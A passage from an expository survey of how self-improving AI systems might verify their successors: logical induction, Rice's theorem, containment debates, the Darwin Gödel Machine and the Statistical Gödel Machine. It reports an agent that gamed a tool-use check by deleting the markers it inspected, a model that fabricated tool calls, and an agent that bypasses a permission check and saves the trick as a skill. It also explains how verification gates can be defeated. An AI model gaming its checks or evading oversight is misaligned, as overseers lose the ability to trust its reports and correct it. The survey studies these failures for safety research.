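Fallenstein showed in 2014 that agents that rely on this kind of probabilistic self-trust can still fall into a version of the procrastination paradox, in which they keep putting off pressing the button.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences it has not yet proved or disproved, and revises them as it runs. The probabilities act as prices in a market. If a sentence has a probability of 0.7, a contract on it costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the sentence turns out to be true. The program sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

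Suppose the market sells the sentence "the summing program returns n(n+1)/2" for successive values of n. If the prices stayed around 0.5, a trader who had noticed the pattern could get rich by buying every one. So the prices for later values of n have to rise towards 1, even before anyone has run the summing program on those values. The program that sets the prices thus learns to anticipate results that would take far longer to prove.

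This includes results about its own later prices, since those are also the outcome of a computation. The self-trust theorem says roughly that, in the long run:

```
P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > 0.95)  ≥  0.95
```

Even if φ currently seems improbable, the program thinks φ at least 95% likely on the supposition that it will later think φ more than 95% likely. It expects that if its later self changes its mind, it will have good reasons. Unlike the agent in the chemical plant, it does not have to work out what the later self will conclude, or why.

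*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why a simpler condition, that a program expects its later probabilities to be right on average, would not be enough. Suppose the program gives φ a probability of one half today, and expects to become certain that φ is true if it is false, and certain that φ is false if it is true. Its later probability will average one half and so be unbiased, but the program would be foolish to trust its later self.

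The exact theorem blurs the 95% line a little, so a later probability very close to the line counts partly as above it. The blurring handles a sentence that says the later self will give it a probability below one half. If the later probability is assumed to be exactly one half, the program gives the sentence a very low probability, because the sentence would then be false. If the later probability is only assumed to be extremely close to one half, the program gives the sentence a probability of roughly one half. The program can therefore defer to its later self in general and still recognize that it can't rely on the exact later probability for this sentence.

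Nobody can use the theorem as a safety proof for a self-improving AI. It describes what happens in the long run and gives no date by which the program becomes trustworthy. The program's early probabilities can be almost anything, as Demski and colleagues point out, and a successor may have to be approved during that period. The definition also allows a program to exploit the market a limited number of times, but one bad approval could be enough for a catastrophe. The calculations are far too slow to be practical. Finally, the theorem is about a program's trust in its own later beliefs, while a designer needs to know what a different and more capable system will do. If that system acts on plans it considers 95% safe, about one in 20 will go wrong even if its probabilities are perfectly accurate.

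### Agents that would leave their own decisions alone

An agent has to trust its successor's decisions as well as its beliefs, since a successor with excellent beliefs could still choose badly. Demski and colleagues therefore ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would leave its later decisions alone instead of rewriting itself, and the answer depends on how the agent makes decisions.

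In one example, a being that predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides at that point refuses. Its design does not tile, because if it could have rewritten itself before the toss, it would have become an agent that pays.

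An agent that follows updateless decision theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself for this game. In the most detailed theorem that Demski and colleagues sketch, such an agent can change its code now to force one of its later choices. A forced choice can be no better than the best one available. The agent knows that it will later choose by the same rule and expects that rule to find the best choice, so it gains nothing by forcing one. It does not need to know what it will later choose.

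The theorem needs strong assumptions to reach this conclusion:

- A rewrite changes exactly one later choice, always works, and cannot cause further rewrites.
- The world rewards what the agent does, and not how its code is written.
- The agent's choices don't depend on guessing its own other choices. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, without remembering its first choice, and gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again, and it would have done better to rewrite itself beforehand.
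- The agent can tell how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is.

The last of these is the hardest to accept. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also has to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's reflective probabilities would make these nested expectations consistent, but no computer can calculate those probabilities.

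Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the assumptions that only a special set of actions can change the agent and that the results of those actions are certain. Instead, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a real machine could damage itself while moving a heavy object. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski calls this an incremental improvement.

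A more realistic theorem would be about agents with limited computing power, for which logical induction is the natural starting point. Demski and Martín Soto worked out a version of updateless decision theory for such agents, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, which are the least reliable ones a logical inductor has.

In late 2024 Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on tiling. He had lost interest in ways around Löb's theorem, because results based on probability seemed strong enough and their solutions less suspicious. He also preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to requiring a proof before every action. His page at MATS, a research training programme, still lists "fundamental unknowns" in how one agent can trust another. One project there models human science and philosophy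 as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when the first should trust the second. This question is closer to what people approving a successor need to know, but no theorem answers it yet.

### A prover that replaced itself ten times

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his doctoral research, has already replaced its own proof checker with a more powerful one several times in a row, proving each new checker reliable before switching to it. Davis and Magnus Myreen describe the program in *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover Is Sound* (2015).

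Milawa starts with a checker so simple that people can read and understand it. It accepts only tiny steps, such as these:

- *Axiom.* For any statement A, write down "not-A or A".
- *Cut.* From "A or B" and "not-A or C", conclude "B or C".

Suppose a proof contains "A or B" and needs "B or A". The first checker has no rule for swapping the two halves, so the proof has to take a detour. It writes down the axiom "not-A or A", then uses the cut rule with A in place of C, and gets "B or A". That is a nuisance in a proof that swaps halves thousands of times. A second checker that accepts swapping as a single step would allow shorter proofs. Milawa can adopt such a checker as follows:

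1. The user writes the second checker as a program that Milawa can reason about.
2. The user supplies a proof that whenever the second checker accepts a proof of a statement, there is also a proof of that statement that the first checker would accept. For swapping, the proof shows how to replace each swap with the axiom and the cut.
3. The first checker goes through this proof and accepts it.
4. Milawa switches to the second checker, which from then on checks all new proofs, including the one that justifies the third checker.

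Davis repeated this until he reached an eleventh level. Later checkers can split a problem into cases, replace expressions with equal ones and carry out proofs by induction in large steps. If one step at each level replaced only ten at the level below, one step at the top would replace ten billion at the bottom. The user does not need to foresee the proofs the eleventh checker will accept, so Milawa meets the Vingean principle in a small way.

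Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because no checker has to prove that whatever it accepts is true. Each checker proves only that the next one accepts nothing the first could not have accepted, given enough time. The eleventh checker is much more convenient than the first, but it can prove exactly the same theorems. The procedure still assumes that when the original logic proves that a proof exists, one does, and Milawa does not try to prove this assumption about itself.

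Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a separate prover with a stronger logic, to prove that the logic of the theorem prover Milawa is sound and that the 2,000 lines of code in its core implement that logic correctly. They had already verified the 7,500 lines of machine code that run Milawa. Together, these results show that Milawa never reports a false statement as proved, as long as HOL4 is sound and the processor behaves as they described it. Trust in Milawa therefore still depends on a stronger theory, which people have to accept without proof from Milawa itself.

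A more recent system differs in what it allows to change. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an AI agent that can rewrite its own tools and its methods for finding proofs, but not the version of Lean that checks them. Its test problems get harder as it improves. A problem counts as solved only when that fixed version of Lean has checked the proof, regardless of what the agent claims. Nobody has to prove anything about the new tools, because a bad tool can waste time but can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

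Both systems work because mathematics supplies an exact standard that stays the same through every improvement. A new checker can go wrong only by accepting something the old one would have rejected. A new controller for a chemical plant, however, is supposed to make decisions the old one would not have made, so its designers would need a definition of a good decision and a world model to show what its decisions lead to. They would also need a proof that covers actions instead of texts. A prover can discard a bad proof before anyone relies on it, but a controller may have already acted on a bad decision before anyone finds the error.

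## What no automatic checker can decide

Milawa's first checker accepted the second only after the user had supplied a proof. A more convenient checker would read the code of a proposed successor and, without a proof from the user, correctly classify it as "good" or "bad", however long that took. Computability theory, the study of which problems programs can solve, shows that no checker can do this for every program.

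### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved the underlying result in his doctoral thesis of 1951:

```
If    a property depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written,
and   some programs have the property and others lack it,
then  no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.
```

For example, suppose a checker could decide whether any given program returns n(n+1)/2 for every n. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The new program is correct exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

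Rice's theorem applies only to checkers that must work for every program, so someone can still prove that the summing loop is correct. It also doesn't apply to properties of the code's text, such as "contains no instruction that opens a network connection", which a checker can decide by reading the code. A gate could check this property instead of "never opens a network connection". It would never accept a program that opens one, but it would reject some harmless programs that contain the instruction and never run it.

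### A candidate that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to self-improvement. The current agent is a program p, and the proposed successor is a program q. Each program has a true score J, which measures how good it is and may be impossible to calculate. The gate takes p and q as input, always stops, and either accepts or rejects q. A change counts as good if J(q) is higher than J(p).

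They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose p outputs 0, so its score is 0, and consider this candidate:

```
q, on input 0:
    run the gate on the pair (p, q)
    if the gate accepts q, output 0
    if the gate rejects q, output 1
```

The candidate has to contain the gate's code and refer to its own. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such a program exists. Since the gate always stops, there are two cases:

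1. The gate accepts q. Then q outputs 0 and scores no better than p, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. It is not sound.
2. The gate rejects q. Then q outputs 1 and scores higher than p, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. It is not complete.

For every gate, there is a candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. The same construction works for any score that depends only on what programs do, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is decades old and that their result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by predicting its decision.

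A gate that rejects q loses one improvement but does no harm, so this failure is less serious for safety than accepting a bad change. The theorem rules out a gate that accepts every good change and no bad ones, but it allows a gate that never accepts a bad change, such as one that requires a proof. It also doesn't show how many good changes such a gate must reject in practice, because candidates like q are contrived.

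### Search, chance and secrecy

A gate's task might be easier if it did not have to judge every candidate. It could search a list of proposals, return one improvement, and report failure only if the list contains none. Moser and colleagues give the searcher the code of the program that generates the list, yet they still construct a generator that defeats it. The first proposal on the list is a program q, and all the others are copies of p. q checks what the searcher returns for this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher chose q and 1 otherwise.

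If the searcher returns q, its choice is wrong because q is then no better than p. If it doesn't return q, then q is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has either returned a copy of p, which is no improvement, or reported failure and missed q.

Adding coin tosses to the gate does not remove the limit set by the first theorem. Suppose a gate used ten coin tosses and had at most a one in three chance of error on any pair of programs. An ordinary program could run the gate once for each of the 1,024 ways the tosses can fall and accept the candidate if at least half the runs accept it. That program would always be right, which the first theorem shows is impossible, so no such gate exists. A gate that uses coin tosses might still be right nearly always on the changes that a particular system actually proposes.

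Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for the proposing system to write q. But q exists whether or not anyone finds it, so the gate still can't be both sound and complete. A system that sees which of its proposals pass can also learn to predict the gate's decisions.

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always stops. But Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that a computer could in principle calculate the outcome of any physical process. If so, some candidate would also defeat a person who always answers by a deadline, though it would have to contain a simulation of that person. In practice, human reviewers have the advantage that an AI cannot run them as part of its own code, although it may learn what they tend to approve.

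### Limits that restore the guarantee

The guarantee holds again if the gate has less to check. Moser and colleagues limit the number of candidates, the time for generating each one and the time for running it. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within its time limit. The gate runs each candidate in turn and returns the first that scores higher than the current agent. It always stops, never returns a candidate with an equal or lower score, and finds an improvement if there is one among the candidates.

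The self-referring candidate q no longer works. To compute the gate's verdict, q would have to run a copy of the gate, and that copy would have to run q. This takes longer than q's time limit, so q scores 0.

The method also covers an agent that interacts with its surroundings if the number of steps is fixed, each step has a finite number of possible actions and observations, and the gate has the exact probability of each response and the exact value of each result. The gate adds up the results of every possible history. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there could be 10^20 histories, which would take about 3,000 years to check at a billion per second. The probabilities also have to come from a world model, which may be wrong.

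Even when the calculation is feasible, the guarantee covers only the limited score. A candidate that behaves well until the time limit and badly afterwards gets the same score as one that always behaves well.

### How six successes become three

Over several rounds, this gap can make a system worse while every test shows it getting better. Moser and colleagues prove this with a series of programs given a set of tasks. The true score counts every task a program eventually completes, while the measured score counts only those it completes within a time limit.

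With six tasks and three updates, the series looks like this:

| Version | Tasks completed in time | Tasks completed late | Tasks failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1 to 6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 2 to 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 1 to 3 | None | 4 to 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and breaks another. The gate cannot distinguish a late success from a failure, so the score rises for the faster task but does not fall for the broken one. The gate accepts all three updates, and the final program can do only half of what the original could. Comparing each version with the original instead of its predecessor would not help, because each version also scores higher than the original.

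Nobody is trying to fool the gate here, and none of the programs refers to itself. Unlike in the case Pu and colleagues described, the system does not revise the criteria for judging its changes, and the gate applies the same test correctly every time.

With a longer time limit, the original would score 6 and the third update 3, revealing the loss. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend using a short limit for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. But the longer limit also misses some losses, and Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

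The example shows that such a decline is possible, not that it is common. A developer is unlikely to start with an agent that finishes nothing on time. But any test that ends after a day can likewise miss harm that takes a month to appear.

### Claims that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from the same mathematics in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They proved that no checker can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof resembles the one about the summing loop. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first in isolation and does something harmful if the first stops. The second program causes harm exactly when the first stops, so a checker that could always predict harm could also always predict whether a program stops, which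 is impossible.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. Predicting what it will do would then be as hard as predicting what every program will do. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that this would not help, because a machine meant to deal with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and would take the state of the world as its input.

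In the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that the result makes a containment algorithm "unusable". The article makes a more cautious claim, allowing for approximate checkers whose error rate can be made as small as one likes, but never zero. A checker could also avoid ever approving a harmful program by refusing any program it cannot settle in time, but it would then refuse some harmless programs too.

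Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that designers need to know about one particular program, not all of them. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Designers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER concedes that the consequences of running a complex AI may still be very hard to predict in practice.

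CSER is right about the logic, and an example that Alfonseca and colleagues use to illustrate the difficulty now supports the reply. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible, for its size, before it stops. In 2021 nobody knew whether the best known machine with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, could be beaten. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it could not, and the program Coq checked the proof. People had answered the question for five-state machines even though no program can answer it for machines of every size.

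The reply is less convincing for a self-improving AI. Designers can make the first system easy to analyse, but the gate then has to check whatever that system proposes, and some proposals may be as hard to analyse as any program. To keep the advantage of a restricted design, the gate has to reject every successor that is outside the restricted class or lacks a proof. The proposing system then has to make its successors easy to check. As with the Gödel machine, the gate misses some real improvements.

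Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can have at best limited, probabilistic confidence in proofs, software and intelligent agents. This is close to Muehlhauser's view that a proof increases confidence without guaranteeing anything. Yampolskiy's claim is as true of arithmetic as of AI, so it cannot by itself show that verifying an AI is hopeless. It also does not distinguish between a remaining doubt of one in ten and one in a billion, which would call for very different decisions.

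Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem to support the view that intelligent systems are unpredictable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a paper from April 2026, goes further and claims to prove, based on the work of Gödel and Turing, that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. But even if no program can answer certain questions about a system, others may be easy. For instance, it may be impossible to determine whether a program will ever print a certain number, but easy to see from its code that it cannot open a network connection.

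Fox objects that Rice's theorem may not apply to containment. Two programs can produce the same outputs even if one of them briefly writes a secret to memory, where an observer could read it, and then erases it. Whether a program leaks secrets therefore depends on how it computes, and Rice's theorem covers only what it computes. This is correct, but the halting problem still rules out a checker that always detects such leaks. Any program can be run in an encoding that never spells out a certain password, with the password written to memory only if the program stops. A checker that always detected this leak could tell whether any program stops, which no program can do. Fox himself suspects, for other reasons, that no program can decide containment.

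### Machines that always stop

Some facts about how a program runs are easy to decide, such as whether it stops within a million steps on a given input. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose designs that rely on this. They accept that no method can check every AI system and conclude that designers should build in the desired property from the start, using parts proved to have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

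An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always stops. If the input always has the same size, a checker could in principle check the output for every possible input. But an input of only 1,000 bits can take 2^1,000 values, a number with 302 digits, so no computer could finish.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs instead of checking the network. A separate program, the judge, examines each output before it takes effect. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a default that the judge is known to accept. The network can be completely opaque, because only outputs that the judge accepts take effect.

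This could suit a self-improving AI because the guarantee does not depend on which network is behind the filter. The system could replace its network many times without anyone having to analyse the new ones, provided that each new network always stops and the system cannot alter the judge. The Lean agent described earlier has a similar arrangement, with a fixed proof checker as the judge.

For an AI that acts in the world, someone has to write the judge, which requires specifying acceptable behaviour. Checking is also harder because an AI agent calls its network in a loop. Ten outputs that are acceptable individually may be harmful in combination, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps, or a design that always reaches one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, that specialists could examine individually. They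 stress that stopping makes it possible to check a system but does not make the system safe.

Even if every program is guaranteed to stop, no checker can decide whether each one is safe unless the inputs are also limited. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs some other program P for n steps, and does something harmful if P has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it is harmful for some n exactly when P eventually stops. Deciding whether it is safe therefore means deciding whether P ever stops, which no checker can do for every P. Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed stopping also makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true for their networks, which take inputs of fixed size, but not for every program that always stops.

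A filter is least helpful when the output it checks is a program, such as a proposed successor, because the filter must then determine what that program will do when it runs. If the successor can be any program, a filter that always reaches a verdict will either approve some bad successors or reject some good ones.

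## Statistical evidence in place of proof

A gate that must accept or reject every possible program will get some of them wrong. Developers can tolerate these errors and try to keep them rare. The usual method is to run each proposed successor on a set of tasks and compare its results with those of the current version.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with scores on programming tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that calls a language model and gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never change. The system rewrites only the code around the model, such as its tools and instructions. Each round has four steps:

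1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and then larger sets if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent can join without scoring higher than its parent. Some ancestors of the best agent after 80 rounds scored worse than their own parents, so a rule requiring improvement at every step would have ended its lineage.

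On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent wrote all the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents were better at making improvements. The changes also helped a model that the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

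The Polyglot figures also show how a small test can overstate a system's ability. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some drop is normal when a search tries many candidates on a few tasks and keeps the top scorer, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

A separate experiment produced a clear case of gaming. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its test results instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. They put special markers in the logs whenever an agent really used a tool, and counted a fault if the markers appeared in the model's own text, which meant it was imitating a tool call. One agent reduced the problem honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers the check looked for. Zhang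 and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and report that gaming was more frequent when they left it visible.

### How behaviour and judges drift

A self-improving system can also get worse without gaming anything. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked how often language models refused requests during 500 steps of self-training. Across three model families and two training methods, refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%. The paper predicts that longer training would probably reduce them further, but in its own measurements the rates had levelled off by the end.

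Even a slow decline in safety could matter over many versions. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that losing 1% of safety compliance per generation compounds to a 40% loss after 50 generations (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor might never notice the decline. The 1% is an assumption, though, and nobody has measured such a steady loss over 50 generations.

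The evaluator can also become less reliable. Pu and colleagues describe a study in which a model's reviews of code became more favourable as the code got worse, and another in which graders became more lenient although the systems they graded had not improved. When one part of a system writes practice tasks and another solves them, the two can increasingly agree on wrong answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the quality of the evaluator limits how well the whole process can work.

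A fixed judge is no guarantee either. Moser and colleagues showed this with their series of updates, which raised the measured score while the true score fell. Ordinary software tests also miss a great deal. In one experiment that Pu and colleagues report, a project's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that changed a program's behaviour. Tests designed to catch such changes rejected 59.9% of them, but also wrongly rejected 4% of the revisions that didn't change behaviour.

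In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain how a single fault can become permanent. Suppose a coding agent gets around a permission check to finish a task. The harm ends there if the agent keeps no record, but if it saves the trick as a reusable skill and scores highly on the task, later versions may inherit the trick and use it routinely.

Gong and colleagues also warn that many studies cited in this area found a weakness in one version of a system, not a decline over successive updates. *SEABench* (2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier comparison, which found that agents were less safe on average after self-improvement but did not establish that self-improvement, rather than chance or something else, had caused the failures. The evidence shows that drift can happen in real systems, but it does not yet show how common drift is,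 or how fast it would proceed in a system whose developers were trying to prevent it.

### A budget for mistakes

Even with better tests, a useless change can pass by luck. A small chance of this on each test adds up over a long series, as it does with catastrophic changes.

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues, which they first released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, limits the chance of making any such mistake over the system's whole life. The designers choose this limit, δ, in advance. It is a risk budget, and the gate spends part of it on each test. One way to divide it is to allow the kth test a chance of error of

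```
α_k = δ / [k(k+1)]
```

If δ is 0.05, the first test gets 0.025, the second about 0.008 and the hundredth about 0.000005. The allowances never add up to more than δ. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), everything in the sum cancels except the first 1 and the last fraction, leaving a total of δ × [1 − 1/(K+1)] after K tests. This is a simple way to meet the earlier condition that the sum of the risks must be finite.

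Before each test, the gate freezes the current version, the candidate, the scoring rule and the method of choosing tasks. It records that it has spent α_k, and only then draws fresh tasks and gives each one to both versions. For every task it notes the difference between their scores, which lies between −1 and 1. If it has fixed the number of tasks, n, beforehand, it accepts the candidate only when

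```
average difference − √(2 ln(1/α_k) / n)  >  0
```

where ln is the natural logarithm. A candidate that is no better than the current version on average has at most a probability α_k of passing. Wu and colleagues call a passed test of this kind a statistical improvement certificate.

Another version of the test lets the gate check results as they arrive. It can be modelled as a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a fixed share of the money on the candidate in every task. If the candidate is no better, the bets are not favourable, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 0.025. The first test has an allowance of 0.025, so it can stop and accept the candidate as soon as the gambler has $40.

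The guarantee for the whole series follows in three lines, counting as a mistake any accepted change that does not raise the expected score:

```
P(at least one mistake)  ≤  P(mistake on test 1) + P(mistake on test 2) + ...
                         ≤  α_1 + α_2 + ...
                         ≤  δ
```

The first line is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The events need not be independent, which matters here because every accepted change influences what the system proposes next. The second line holds only if each test is valid given everything that happened before it, so the gate must freeze the candidate before drawing the tasks. The third line follows from how the gate divides the budget.

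If the scoring rule and the mix of tasks also stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change is a real improvement and the expected score never falls. The theorem does not guarantee progress, because the gate can still reject every good proposal.

### The part that the system may not rewrite

The proof assumes that the system cannot alter its own gate. In Wu and colleagues' design, a protected layer holds the scoring code, the access to test data, the statistical test code and the record of risk used so far. The system may rewrite the model, the training procedure or the code for doing tasks, but nothing in this layer. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that removed the markers had found a part of the scoring process that it could still change.

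The record of how much of the risk budget has been used needs as much protection as the score. If a crash or restart reset the test number to 1, the gate would use the same budget twice. Failed and interrupted tests also count against the budget, because otherwise a system could keep retesting the same useless candidate until it passed by luck.

This makes the Statistical Gödel Machine less free than Schmidhuber's design, which can rewrite or delete its own proof searcher. Designers who want to replace the checker need a separate argument for the new one, because a certificate from the old checker covers only changes outside the protected layer. The theorem also depends on the layer working as intended, which would be harder to assume if the system were much better at finding security holes than the people who built the layer.

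### What certainty costs

For a candidate whose true average gain is μ, Wu and colleagues give a number of tasks that is enough for the fixed-size test to accept it with probability at least 1 − β:

```
n  >  (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²
```

Suppose the gain is 0.02, or two percentage points on a success rate, and the designers want a 90% chance of recognising it, so that β is 0.1. With δ at 0.05, the formula gives these sizes:

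| Test | Allowed chance of error | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | About 59,100 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | About 125,600 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.00000000000005 | About 249,000 |

The millionth test has an allowance 500 billion times smaller than the first, but it needs only about four times as many tasks. Just halving the gain from 0.02 to 0.01 also multiplies every figure in the last column by four. A long series of improvements must eventually consist of small gains, because a score between 0 and 1 has room for at most 50 gains of 0.02. A more efficient test might need fewer tasks than the formula gives.

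The tiny numbers in the middle column limit the chance of accepting a change that does not raise the average score. They do not limit the chance that the change leads to a catastrophe. Suppose a candidate does better on average but causes a disaster on one task in a million. A test with 59,100 tasks has about a 6% chance of including such a task, and one bad result would hardly affect the average. To show with 95% confidence that disasters occur on fewer than one task in a million, the gate would need about three million tasks without one. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover catastrophic losses of this kind.

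The numbers also depend on the test tasks being a fair sample of the work the system will do. A one in 1,000 chance that this assumption is false would matter far more than an allowance of five in 100 trillion, as with the calculated risks that Ord and colleagues discussed.

### Two thousand simulated runs

Wu and colleagues tried their gate on a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. Only the number of intervals could be changed, and there were seven options. The score was the share of 36 curves for which the error was at most 0.001. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each and compared four policies. One adopted any change that did better on a quick screening with eight tasks. Two others required a further test with up to 1,024 comparisons. Of these, one allowed a 5% chance of error in every test, and the other used the shrinking allowances of the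 Statistical Gödel Machine. The last policy rejected every change.

| Policy | Runs with at least one mistake | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 5% chance of error per test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Careful testing eliminated the observed mistakes, but it used about nine times as many comparisons and raised the final success rate by less than two percentage points. The shared budget did no better than a 5% limit on each test. When the permitted error was 0.0001, even the quick screening made no mistakes, and all three policies that accepted changes finished with the same 60.96% success rate.

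A second set of simulations, with artificial gains and losses, did show a difference between the two stricter policies. Between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs with the 5% limit contained a mistake, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for the Statistical Gödel Machine. Nearly all the mistakes it avoided were changes with no effect, so it prevented little harm. It also missed many real improvements. In the setting where the largest available gain was 0.10 and past changes did not affect later proposals, it accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes per run instead of 1.30, and ended with about a quarter of the total gain.

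Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on a real image-recognition neural network. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, did 11.9 percentage points better than the current version in 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The next candidate had done 0.4 points better during development, but did 0.02 points worse in another 25,000 comparisons, so the gate kept the current version. The procedure can therefore both accept and reject changes, but two decisions are too few to show whether the error limit would hold over a long series.

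### Whether the acceptances must run out

The missed improvements in the second simulation came partly from a cap of 512 comparisons per test. By the tenth test, a real gain of 0.10 had only a 4.6% chance of passing, and no test with the same cap and allowance could have raised that chance above 14.6%. Wu and colleagues prove that in this simulated setting, a gate with a fixed cap on fresh evidence will eventually stop accepting anything, even if good proposals keep coming.

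Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, makes a broader claim in a single-author preprint from March. It concerns gates that reduce each proposed change to a few measurements and then classify it as safe or unsafe. At step n, let δ_n be the chance that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and TPR_n, the true positive rate, the chance that it accepts one if it is safe. Scrivens asks for both of these conditions:

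```
δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + ...         is finite
TPR_1 + TPR_2 + TPR_3 + ...   is infinite
```

If the first condition holds and no step is certain to let an unsafe change pass, the system has some chance of never adopting an unsafe change. The second condition means that the system never stops accepting safe changes.

The two conflict when safe and unsafe changes can produce similar measurements. A gate that becomes stricter in order to exclude more of the unsafe changes must then also exclude more of the safe ones. Scrivens expresses this as a bound:

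```
TPR_n  ≤  C × δ_n^β
```

C and β depend on how much the measurements overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. (This is not the β in the sample-size formula.) Suppose δ_n is 1/n² and β is 2/3. Then TPR_n is at most C/n^(4/3). The sum of these terms is finite, so the expected number of safe changes that the gate ever accepts is also finite. The same holds whenever δ_n falls like 1/n^p with p greater than 1, if the overlap meets a technical condition.

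Scrivens gives an example with a million steps, in which the measurements of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart and the δ_n add up to 1. Even if every proposal were safe, the best possible classifier would accept only about 87 of them. A verifier that accepts only changes it can prove safe, and finds a proof for half of the safe ones, would accept 500,000. A total of 1 is generous, since it would let one unsafe change through on average if every proposal were unsafe. With a total of 0.05, the same formula gives only about eight acceptances for the classifier.

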